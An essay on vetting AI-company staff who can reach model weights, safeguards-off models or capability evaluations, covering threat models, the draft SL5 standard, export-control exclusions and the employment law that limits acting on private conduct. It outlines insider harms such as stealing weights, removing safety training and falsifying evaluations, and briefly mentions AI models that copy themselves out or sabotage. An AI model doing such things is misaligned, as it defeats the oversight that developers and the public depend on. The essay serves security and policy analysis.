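# When Personal Conduct Justifies Barring Staff from Safety-Critical AI Systems

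## Who can reach the most dangerous AI systems, and what it means to bar them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, keep parts of those systems from the public and from many of their own staff. But some employees and contractors can, depending on their role, copy a model, run it with its safety restrictions removed, or carry out the tests that show how dangerous it is. Security specialists call these people insiders, meaning people with authorised access who could use it, knowingly or not, to cause harm. Companies try to limit this danger partly through vetting, which means checking people before they get access and for as long as they have it.

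A background check may turn up an old conviction, a gambling debt or an affair that could expose someone to blackmail. The company then has to decide whether personal conduct, meaning conduct outside work and without the employer's systems, justifies keeping that person away from a particular system. Governments have faced this question for decades with people who handle state secrets, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and have written rules for it. AI companies have published little of comparable detail.

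### What an insider could do

A trained AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these weights over and over until the model produces useful answers, which takes huge amounts of computing, but copying the finished weights only requires moving some large files. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model without help from the company that made it.

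The developer's safeguards offer little protection once someone has stolen a copy of the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a thief could train the safety measures out of a stolen model, use it to automate AI research or misuse it on a large scale. The paper treats theft as a different kind of loss from sabotage or misuse inside the company, because the developer no longer has any control over the stolen copy.

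Some insiders could misuse a dangerous model without stealing it. AI companies normally train a model to refuse requests for help with, say, a nerve agent, but for internal work they also keep "safeguards-off" versions that do not refuse, which Delaney and colleagues call "helpful-only" models. Testers want these versions because refusals hide what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, used a safeguards-off version of Claude Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols, compared with an older model and with no AI. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. An employee with permission to run a safeguards-off version could put dangerous requests to it for private purposes or on behalf of someone else.

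That virology trial was a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help with serious harm such as building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. The tester sees whatever the model produces. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on export controls and AI staff, makes the legal point that evaluating chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber abilities could release information that the US government controls to the tester.

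Evaluation results matter as much as the outputs. A company consults them when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it, so an evaluator who hid a bad result could get a dangerous model released with weak protection. Delaney and colleagues count interference with evaluations as sabotage, along with poisoning the data or corrupting the code the company uses to train its next models. They warn that such tampering could compound over time and may be hard to detect.

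These acts differ in what they require and how they cause harm. Someone can steal weights in a single act, and nobody can recall the copy. Misusing a model with its safeguards off requires a harmful purpose and usually further work in the physical world or on other people's networks. Falsifying a test requires expertise and a position of trust, and it does damage only if the company relies on the result. A fact about someone's private life may therefore be relevant to one of these acts and barely relevant to another. Heavy debt, for example, is an obvious motive for selling weights but a much weaker one for falsifying a safety test.

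### Exclusion, dismissal and punishment

Exclusion means denying or withdrawing a person's access to a particular system or task. The person may keep their job, salary and all other access. Dismissal ends employment, and refusal to hire prevents it. Punishment differs from all of these because it responds to a past wrong and should fit its severity.

Exclusion rests on a judgement that this person, with this access, is more likely than others to cause harm in future. A company may therefore have good reason to exclude an employee who has done nothing blameworthy, such as one whose lawful but secret relationship might leave them open to blackmail. An employee who cheated on a tax return ten years ago and has since repaid the money deserved a penalty, but may pose no particular risk now, in which case the company has no reason to exclude them.

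In Delaney and colleagues' framework, an insider causes harm only when means, motive and opportunity come together. The model supplies the means. They class a company's vetting as evidence about motive and its access controls as evidence about opportunity. When a company bars someone for personal conduct, it infers something about motive from that person's private life and responds by removing the opportunity. It doesn't have to change the person or prove an intention. But the inference has to be sound, and an employer who merely disapproves of the conduct has not shown anything about motive.

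A case from June 2026 shows exclusion without dismissal on a large scale. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Just Security recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access. Those employees had lost access to two systems for more than two weeks, but not their jobs. The controls were based on nationality, however, and not on anyone's conduct. Just Security argues that such decisions should depend on an individual's contacts and conduct wherever the law allows.

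Exclusion can also be much narrower. US arms-export rules carry a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests that companies would probably exclude these employees from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as certain evaluations, without restricting their general access to models. A company worried about an employee's private conduct can similarly withdraw that person's right to export weights while still letting them query the model.

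The distinction between exclusion and dismissal is easy to overstate, though, because an exclusion meant as a precaution about one system can still end a career. Someone whose whole job is to look after model weights has little job left without access to them. Only a handful of companies do this kind of work, so an excluded specialist has few places to go. The exclusion may also follow them to a new employer. Applicants for US security clearances have to report earlier denials and revocations, and a company that models its own form on the government's questionnaire would presumably ask about them too.

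### How access is graded

Checks on staff should depend first on what their access lets them do. An article in Just Security proposes that most staff at an AI company need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability evaluations would face a closer review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the heaviest scrutiny, for which the article suggests adapting SEAD 4, the US government's adjudicative guidelines for security clearances.

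The wider system of security levels comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels for companies that hold valuable models. A company at Level 1 can hold off amateurs, while one at Level 5 could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the RAND researchers mapped 38 routes of attack and estimated how feasible each one was. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, places insiders at Level 3 together with the more advanced criminal groups. AI companies do not publish their security levels, but the speaker's personal estimate was that most of the leading ones were then finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level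 3.

RAND's levels grade a company's defences. The most detailed public scheme for grading the people behind those defences is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) that the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with government specialists and security engineers from AI companies. The draft is not binding and is meant to let companies reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, years of time and up to a billion dollars.

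Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on how much access the position gives to protected models and critical infrastructure, and reviews the assignment each year. Employees at every level complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure packet modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire, and the company draws on sources that a private firm may lawfully use. The requirements increase with the level.

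| Sensitivity level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (baseline corporate access) and SenL-2 | Disclosure packet, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet, closer monitoring | Also reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Also notice of travel and acceptance of dual authorisation |
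| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave |

Rescreening happens every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. This small gap suggests that Thiergart and colleagues put more weight on the depth of screening than on its frequency. The company also rescreens employees when they move to a more sensitive role or when monitoring detects a triggering event. It can suspend access if signs of risk emerge. From the third level upwards, the obligations extend into private life, since employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work.

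The draft would also place all the hardware of the protected network, and every place from which staff can access it, inside hardened areas called Red Zones. Only SenL-5 holders could enter these without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times (two-person control, which can also serve as an alternative to exclusion). Read literally, this means that every researcher who works on the network must either hold SenL-5, the highest level, or be constantly escorted by someone who does. That is hard to reconcile with the description of SenL-5 as a set of compartmented custodian roles. It also makes exclusion more severe, because someone who dropped from SenL-5 to SenL-4 would nominally keep their job but need an escort to reach their desk.

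The draft standard covers whom to check, how often and with what paperwork, but it does not settle which facts should count against a person. Thiergart and colleagues leave the adjudication criteria and detailed vetting procedures to a separate document on the sensitivity levels.

They also question whether private vetting is sufficient for Level 5, or whether governments would have to take part through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The doubt is reasonable, because a state that wants a model badly enough can prepare a recruit whose paperwork and referees are in order, and a company has no intelligence files to check them against. They leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and how far companies can monitor staff in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

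In the web edition of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* sets out two routes in response to this doubt. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates people and decides on their access under its existing powers. The Task Force considers this the stronger assurance, but it depends on the government's participation and perhaps on new law. The second is the sensitivity-level scheme, which a company can adopt by itself, though it would still benefit considerably from information that governments hold. The choice affects employees as well as security, because officials apply established criteria on the government route, whereas on the industry route an employer investigates and judges its own staff.

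### What is in force and what companies say

The US government has taken a step towards the first route, on paper. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump directed the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing AI companies to help secure their most advanced technology. Help with personnel vetting is one of several kinds of assistance the partnerships "may include". The officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop them.

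The wording commits the government to partnerships but leaves vetting optional. Just Security still treated the help as uncertain in an article written after the end of June, and it is not publicly known whether any agency has since begun vetting an AI company's staff. According to the article, companies would want the help because California law lets job candidates request a copy of certain outside reports about them, which deters companies from commissioning checks for foreign influence. Under a partnership, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, so the company would be excluding people on grounds it might never see.

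In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues report that the code requires signatories to protect against insider threats, and that it extends this term to AI models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage. Signatories must also describe their security measures to the European AI Office. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are less strict. They require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, but they set no minimum for what the plan must contain.

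The companies describe their screening mostly in general terms. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff, and its stock-market filing warns of applicants who use false identities. OpenAI told the same newspaper that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously. Its Preparedness Framework, which Delaney and colleagues quote, calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. The passage they quote from Google DeepMind's framework concerns a model that undermines human control, not staff. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, employees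 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all been warned about outsiders who might befriend or bribe them for information.

It is harder to establish how tightly access is held in practice. In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described "information tenting" at OpenAI, under which only people formally admitted to a project could see or discuss it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* suggests looser control. It followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room, and it cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defence against insiders and others. The two accounts may describe different years or different projects,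 and access to code is not the same as access to weights. If the five are right, though, barring someone from one system would have achieved less than it appeared to, because they could still have seen much of what mattered elsewhere.

No company specifies in these statements which private conduct would end an employee's access. "Strict vetting" could mean a search of criminal records or a full inquiry into someone's debts and relationships. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities among the mechanisms that companies and governments should develop together. Such vetting was not among the ten areas that participants rated most important.

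Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could help a malicious employee get around them. This is a convincing reason to keep monitoring techniques and alert thresholds confidential, but a much weaker one for conduct criteria, which employees need to know in order to comply with them or disclose a problem early. The US government publishes its adjudicative guidelines for people with access to state secrets, although foreign intelligence services can read them too.

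## What counts as personal conduct, and which of it the law protects

Personal conduct is what a person does or fails to do outside work, such as gambling, hitting a partner or not filing a tax return. A background check that finds such conduct will usually also show where the person was born, whom they married, what illnesses they have had and what they think of their employer. A security team that dislikes the file as a whole can easily count all of it as conduct, though the law treats these facts very differently.

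SEAD 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sorts security concerns under thirteen headings. The heading "Personal Conduct" mainly concerns dishonesty and rule-breaking, above all lying or refusing to answer during vetting. It also covers misuse of an employer's time, which is conduct at work. Most of what people ordinarily mean by personal conduct comes under the headings for sexual behaviour, money, alcohol, drugs and crime, so the official category is little help in defining the term here.

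One practical check is whether the concern can be stated as something the person did. "She hid a relationship that she had agreed to report" passes, but "her husband is Chinese", "he has depression" and "she thinks the company is reckless" do not.

### Five boundaries and five hard cases

An employee who copies files to a private drive is engaging in conduct at work, because they are misusing access that the company gave them. The company can establish this from its own logs without looking into anyone's private life. A protest against AI companies is harder to classify. Suppose a safety tester spends a Saturday outside her company's office with a placard calling for a halt to its largest training run. This is personal conduct, even though her employer is the target, because she is off duty and uses none of the company's systems. It would become conduct at work if she used her pass to let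 other protesters in or copied unpublished test results onto the placard.

Nationality, ethnicity and sexual orientation are statuses rather than conduct. US agencies once excluded staff for being gay. ODNI's guidelines now forbid an adverse inference based solely on sexual orientation, but they still cover sexual behaviour that is criminal or exposes someone to coercion. A decade-old conviction stems from conduct, but a company that bars everyone with a criminal record treats it as a permanent status. ODNI directs clearance officers to consider the behaviour itself. Credible evidence of a crime counts even without a charge, and an old crime counts for less if the person has since made restitution, kept a job and not reoffended.

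**Belief and lawful speech.** Publishing an extremist post is an act, and a threat to shoot a named official is a crime that a company can treat like other violent conduct. But much extremist writing is lawful in the United States, and a company that objects to lawful writing is really objecting to the belief. ODNI's guideline on allegiance covers even "sympathy" with people who use or advocate force to overthrow or influence the government, so a clearance officer may weigh a lawful post. A private company that did the same would be judging political loyalty, which is a strange task for an employer, and would still have to explain what the post had to do with a model. If a post is pseudonymous, the company is more likely to make a mistake, such as identifying the wrong author or treating an ordinary wish for privacy as a sign of something to hide.

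**Health.** Drug dependence is a medical condition that usually involves conduct, such as buying illegal drugs. Someone in treatment may have stopped the conduct but still have the condition. ODNI's guidelines list a diagnosis of alcohol or substance use disorder as potentially disqualifying in itself. Someone in treatment for alcohol can offset the diagnosis by making satisfactory progress, provided they have not been treated before and relapsed. Drug treatment counts in the same way only once the programme is complete, so until then the person has to rely on other evidence, such as a record of abstinence. A company interested only in conduct would ask whether the person is still using drugs and whether the use has affected their reliability.

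**Association.** A relationship with a foreign official involves choices, unlike having a cousin in a foreign ministry, but it is not misconduct. The concern is how the official might use it. ODNI treats foreign contacts as a concern when they create a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, even if the employee has done nothing wrong, and counts prompt reporting in the employee's favour. The company may need to manage the relationship even if the employee reports it. Concealing it after agreeing to report such contacts is a matter of conduct, because the employee has broken a promise.

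### Exclusion by status: the Commerce Department's letter

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, is a clear case of exclusion by status. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces the central passage, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended the licence requirement to "deemed exports". Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the requirement applied to foreign researchers working in San Francisco.

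Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition of "foreign person" excludes lawful residents of the United States. Under this definition, an Indian engineer with a green card could keep using the models, while an Indian colleague on a work visa could not.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to the government's belief that it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Neither reason concerns a particular employee, and the order covered Canadians as well as Russians. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends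 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls it unprecedented to require a licence on these grounds for every foreign person, regardless of country. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. The employees waited two weeks for legal clearance to use one model and eighteen days for the other. Both the ban and the exemption applied to them as a group, so no employee could be exempted earlier by showing a clean record.

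The legal basis for excluding people by nationality was doubtful for ordinary users, who send a prompt and get an answer without seeing the model's inner workings. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release of technology, but accepts that access to the weights probably is one. If that is right, the legal basis is strongest for the small group who handle weights, and a company also has the most reason to examine these people individually.

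In a Just Security article on vetting foreign staff, Khawam and Schnabel argue for judging individuals by their contacts and conduct, and point to an existing rule for military technology. Under section 126.18 of the US arms-export regulations, nationality alone does not prohibit access. The rule permits certain transfers if the organisation relies on a clearance from the host government or screens employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. Khawam and Schnabel also stress the downside of excluding people by nationality, citing an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

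Nationality is also a poor guide to the danger, since a rule based on it excludes a loyal Canadian and admits an American who has taken a bribe. A test based on contacts is still linked to nationality, because almost anyone with parents in Chengdu will travel regularly to China and stay in contact with Chinese nationals. Its advantage is that the company can ask what the contact involves. Ten minutes of questions can distinguish a weekly call to a mother from unpaid work for a state laboratory, even if both look the same on a checklist.

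Other laws would restrict a company that excluded foreigners on its own initiative. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns employers not to use export controls as a reason to limit jobs to US citizens. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum may also handle controlled technology without a licence. The department still enforces the ban on citizenship discrimination. Three days after Lutnick's letter, it settled with Whirlpool, which had demanded unnecessary papers from non-citizens, for $125,000 in penalties and a $100,000 back-pay fund (Justice Department, *Settlements and Lawsuits*). That ban covers hiring, firing and recruitment, so it may not apply to a company that keeps someone employed but withdraws one kind of access. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bars national-origin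 discrimination in the terms of employment generally, is the more likely obstacle.

### What at-will employment leaves open

In almost all of the United States, an employer needs no reason to dismiss someone. California's Labor Code, as quoted in ALFA International's *California* (2024), allows a job with no fixed term to end "at the will of either party on notice to the other". An employer who may dismiss a person without cause may ordinarily also revoke that person's access to one system without cause. Unless a contract, a company policy or a statute provides otherwise, the employer does not have to show that the conduct relates to the role, treat similar cases alike or hear the employee first.

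The law forbids employers from acting on a list of specific reasons, and private conduct that isn't on the list is mostly unprotected. A company could usually lawfully exclude someone who looks after model weights for gambling heavily at a licensed casino or having an affair, even if the decision made no sense as a security measure.

Courts have read California's protection for "lawful conduct occurring during nonworking hours away from the employer's premises" much more narrowly than the California Employers Association, whose *How to Address Off the Clock Misconduct* (2026) advises members that they may not refuse to hire, demote, suspend or discharge anyone over such conduct. The phrase comes from section 96(k) of the state's Labor Code, quoted in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). It is part of a list of claims that the Labor Commissioner can take up for employees who have lost wages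 through demotion, suspension or discharge, which does not describe an employee excluded from one system on full pay.

In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance Corp* (2003), the California Court of Appeal ruled for a finance company that had dismissed its national sales manager over a relationship with a subordinate. The court held that section 96(k) creates no new rights and only gives the commissioner a procedure for enforcing existing ones. According to the law firm Kronick, it also found that the manager could expect less privacy because the company had already told him it saw a conflict of interest. An AI company that wants to act on relationships with foreign officials would therefore be wise to announce a reporting rule first.

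A related provision, section 98.6 of the California Labor Code (2026), forbids "any adverse action" over the off-duty conduct described in section 96(k), which seems broad enough to cover a loss of access. But in *Grinzi v. San Diego Hospice* (2004), the California Court of Appeal held that the legislature had not meant section 98.6 to protect conduct that the Labor Code doesn't otherwise protect. The employee said the hospice had dismissed her for belonging to an investment group that it considered an illegal pyramid scheme. The court also rejected her First Amendment argument, because the amendment restricts the government and not private employers. The broad reading in employers' guides is a sensible way to avoid lawsuits, but an excluded employee would be unwise to rely on it.

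Political activity has firmer protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the California Labor Code forbid employers to make rules that keep employees out of politics or control their political activities, or to threaten dismissal for that purpose. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court interpreted "political activities" to include campaigning for a cause as well as for a candidate. The safety tester with her placard would have a good argument that these sections cover her. The employee who wrote the extremist post might have one too, provided the post is political and contains no threat.

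New York's law protects more activities but defines them more narrowly. Section 201-d of its Labor Law covers political activities outside working hours, lawful recreation, the lawful use of products such as alcohol and cannabis, and union membership. But the statute defines political activities as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Can Private Employees Be Fired for Out-of-Office Political Speech?* A protest against an AI company is none of these. The tester would have to argue that the protest was recreation, and the association considers the scope of that category remarkably uncertain. A state appeals court held in *State v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1995) that romance is not recreation, so the statute offers little protection to an employee who is dating a foreign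 diplomat.

Federal labour law protects non-supervisory employees in any state who act together over their working conditions, and this may cover some protests. The law firm Littler gives rallies about sick leave or the minimum wage as likely examples. A protest about AI's danger to the public would be harder to bring under this protection than one about the company's treatment of its own testers.

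### Criminal records, drugs and health

California's Fair Chance Act bars employers with five or more staff from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. They must then assess the individual case, considering how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. They may withdraw the offer only if the record has a direct and adverse relationship with the duties of that job. State regulations extend these rules to existing employees who apply for a different position. The Labor Code also bars employers from asking about most arrests that did not end in a conviction, whereas a clearance officer who follows ODNI's guidelines can weigh a credible allegation that never reached court.

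A decade-old conviction may not come to light, because agencies that compile background reports in California generally must leave out convictions more than seven years old, counted from the end of the case, release or parole. A company that searches the court records itself avoids this limit, but it must still assess individually whether the conviction relates directly to the job. That relationship is easy to show between a recent fraud and a job guarding valuable files, but would be hard to show for a bar fight at the age of 22.

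Since January 2024, California has also barred employers from penalising people for using cannabis off the job and away from the workplace, and from asking applicants about past use. Employers may still act against someone who is impaired at work. California employers may obtain credit reports only for certain kinds of job.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the medical questions an employer may ask depend on the stage of employment. Before an offer, an employer may not ask about disabilities. After the offer, it may require a medical examination if everyone entering that kind of job has to take one. Once the person starts work, medical questions must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Act does not protect someone who is currently using illegal drugs when the employer acts because of that use. It can protect a person who has stopped and has completed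 a supervised rehabilitation programme or is still in one. Alcohol dependence can also qualify as a disability, though the employer may hold a dependent employee to the same standards of behaviour as everyone else.

These rules limit how much of SEAD 4 a company could adopt under the proposal to adapt it for the most sensitive AI jobs. A company that copied all the guidelines would treat a diagnosis as a possible ground for exclusion, and would find it hard to defend barring someone who was in treatment and no longer using drugs. It could keep the parts about current illegal drug use or incidents of drunkenness.

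Under Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Without such a law, the employee's consent is not enough. What a company may ask therefore depends on the country. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and probably does not count as authorisation.

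The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, kept Article 10 after leaving the EU. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lists the conditions, including consent, under which an employer may process criminal records. In England and Wales, most convictions also become "spent" after a set time under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974. A conviction is normally spent one year after the end of a sentence of a year or less, and in most cases seven years after the end of a sentence above four years. A spent conviction is not a proper ground for excluding a person from a job or prejudicing them in any way at work. That wording is broad enough to include the loss of access to a single system, which many of the American rules do not clearly cover.

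### Who can use the security exceptions

Most of these laws make some allowance for security or for sensitive work.

| Rule | Exception that could matter to an AI company |
|---|---|
| California: political activity | None in the text |
| California: conviction records | Jobs for which a law requires a criminal check or excludes people with certain records |
| California: off-duty cannabis | Jobs that need a federal background investigation or clearance; drug tests that federal law, funding or contracts require |
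| California: credit reports | Several kinds of job, including those with access to trade secrets |
| New York: section 201-d | Activity that creates a material conflict of interest over trade secrets or other business interests |
| US: citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing | Limits that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires |
| US: Title VII, including national origin | Jobs under a federal national-security programme whose requirements the person has not met |
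| US: ADA | Action that another federal law requires |
| EU: criminal-record data | Processing under official authority, or with authorisation in EU or national law |
| England and Wales: spent convictions | Jobs that a ministerial order lists, some of them for national security |

Any company with secrets to protect can rely on New York's conflict-of-interest clause and California's rule on credit reports. Model weights are clearly trade secrets, so a California company may look into the finances of the people who guard them. Nearly all the other exceptions depend on a government requirement. They don't cover a company that adopts strict vetting only because it takes the danger seriously, so its weights custodians are legally ordinary employees.

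The rules above are a problem for the "Private SF-86" in the draft SL5 standard. The government's form asks about arrests, illegal drug use and some mental-health history. A California company that asked every applicant the same questions would probably break several of those rules just by asking. Government help with vetting would not automatically solve this, because help that a company can decline isn't a legal requirement. Most of the American exceptions could apply if a contract or regulation made the checks compulsory for particular jobs.

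## How a link between conduct and role is shown

An employer that may lawfully act on someone's private conduct still has to decide whether the conduct has anything to do with the access. Lawyers call this connection the nexus. "She gambles, so she might sell the weights" skips most of the argument. Spelled out in full, the argument makes four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The conduct happened.
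2. It shows a weakness or tendency that the person still has.
3. The role gives that weakness or tendency a way to cause harm.
4. Existing safeguards would not stop the harm.

### Where a case can fail

A security team can be wrong about the conduct itself. A court record may belong to someone else with the same name, or an accusation may come from a former partner during a custody dispute. An admission, a reliable document or a witness with nothing to gain would help establish whether the conduct happened. The sensitivity of the role has no bearing on that question.

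Past misconduct may reveal little about the person now. Suppose an employee who guards model weights stole from a shop at 19 and has had a clean record in the fifteen years since. To claim that he is still dishonest, the company needs more recent evidence. It also has to name the weakness precisely. An employee can hardly rebut a charge of "poor judgement", because it fits almost anything a person later regrets. A more specific claim, such as "takes things when he thinks nobody is watching", can be checked against his later behaviour.

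Some people have a real weakness but no way to do damage with it. A press officer who cannot keep his friends' secrets has little to leak if he only sees announcements a day before the public does. To show that a role makes damage possible, the company needs a list of the person's permissions and a description of a particular act the person might commit, including which system it would involve and who would be harmed.

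Safeguards may also keep the conduct from leading to harm. Bribing a custodian achieves little if another team must approve every export of the weights and the network blocks large transfers. The best evidence that the safeguards work is a trial in which someone with the custodian's permissions tries to get past them. A written policy is poor evidence because staff may not follow it. For example, a colleague may have shared his approval code to avoid phone calls at night. The safeguards must also work against the particular employee, so logs are not enough if the custodian can edit them.

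Confidence in the whole argument falls with every claim it depends on. If a security team is 80 per cent sure of each of four claims, assuming that the earlier ones are true, it should be about 41 per cent sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A company might still act on 41 per cent when the possible loss is very large. But the team is unlikely to notice how weak the combined case is if it discusses its overall impression of the employee instead of each claim separately.

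### What courts and arbitrators require

The best-known American decision requiring a specific link between conduct and job is *Norton v. Macy* (1969), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered NASA's dismissal of a budget analyst for "immoral conduct". In October 1963, two officers of the Washington police morals squad saw the analyst, Clifford Norton, pick up a man in his car, drive him once around Lafayette Square and drop him off. They arrested both men and questioned them for two hours, partly about their sexual histories. The head of the squad called NASA's security chief, who listened to the end of the interview and then took Norton to a NASA office for further questioning.

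Norton was a veteran with statutory job protection, so NASA could dismiss him only for a cause that would promote "the efficiency of the service". The court accepted that he had made a homosexual advance but found no effect on his work. The official who dismissed him considered his work very good, saw no significant security problem and had asked personnel staff whether NASA could avoid dismissing him. His colleagues did not know about the advance. NASA's remaining grounds were an agency custom of dismissing people for such conduct and a fear of scandal if it happened again. Chief Judge Bazelon held that a court must be able to discern "some reasonably foreseeable, specific connection" between the conduct and the efficiency of the service.

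This standard requires less than proof of harm. The court gave examples of connections that would at least be relevant, such as blackmail that endangers classified communications or notoriety that affects an employee's dealings with the public. NASA lost because it had not acted for any of these reasons. Judge Tamm, who dissented, thought Norton was an obvious target for extortion, but the deciding official had considered security and found too little to influence his decision. An AI company would be in NASA's position if it barred someone from a model because the conduct was distasteful and only afterwards looked for a way it could cause harm.

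The court also had to explain its own earlier decision in *Dew v. Halaby* (1963), which upheld the dismissal of an air traffic controller over past homosexual acts, partly because he was responsible for many lives. That decision is a weak precedent for an AI company to rely on, because the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and the aviation agency then reinstated the controller with back pay before the justices could rule.

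In 1978 Congress adopted a similar principle in section 2302(b)(10) of title 5 of the US Code, which forbids federal managers to discriminate over conduct that does not adversely affect the performance of the employee or of others, though they may consider criminal convictions. According to MSPB's *Prohibited Personnel Practice 10*, a guide from the board that hears federal employees' appeals, the provision's sponsor had in mind matters such as psychiatry, outside interests and membership of a women's or taxpayers' organisation. The board has never settled exactly what an employee must prove. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which investigates complaints, calls the employing agency's burden "significant" in *Discrimination*.

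"Performance" would be a poor word for an AI company to borrow, though, because someone preparing to copy a model may do excellent work until the day they leave. Read literally, a rule about performance would protect the conduct that pointed to the theft. "Efficiency of the service" is vaguer but can include security.

Federal agencies also have easier ways to establish a connection. They may show that the conduct damaged the agency's mission or its trust in the employee, and in egregious cases the appeals board presumes a connection. In *Michael Brown v. Department of the Navy* (OpenJurist), an administrative judge upheld a dismissal over an affair partly because the Marine Corps had lost confidence in the employee's job performance. One board member dissented because she thought the Corps had not proved a connection. Her doubt is understandable, since a manager who disapproves of an employee's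 affair can nearly always say truthfully that he trusts the employee less. A company that relies on lost trust should have to say what it no longer trusts the person to do.

Article 23-A of New York's Correction Law sets a test that binds private employers, but only for criminal records. It forbids them to act on an earlier conviction unless there is a "direct relationship" between the offence and the job, or employing the person would involve an unreasonable risk to property or to the safety or welfare of particular people or the public. FindLaw's *Unfair discrimination against persons previously convicted of one or more criminal offenses* quotes both exceptions. The statute, reproduced in IntelliCorp's *New York Correction Law Article 23-A*, covers employers with ten or more staff and defines a direct relationship as a direct bearing on the person's fitness or ability to perform at least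 one duty of the job.

The first exception resembles California's rule on convictions, but the second can cover cases that the first does not. A conviction for building a pipe bomb may have little to do with an evaluator's duties, but giving that person a model that answers questions about explosives could pose an unreasonable risk to the public. Article 23-A applies only to convictions from before the person got the job, and it does not protect an applicant who deliberately misrepresents something, according to SUNY's *Criminal Convictions Article 23 A NYS Correction Law*.

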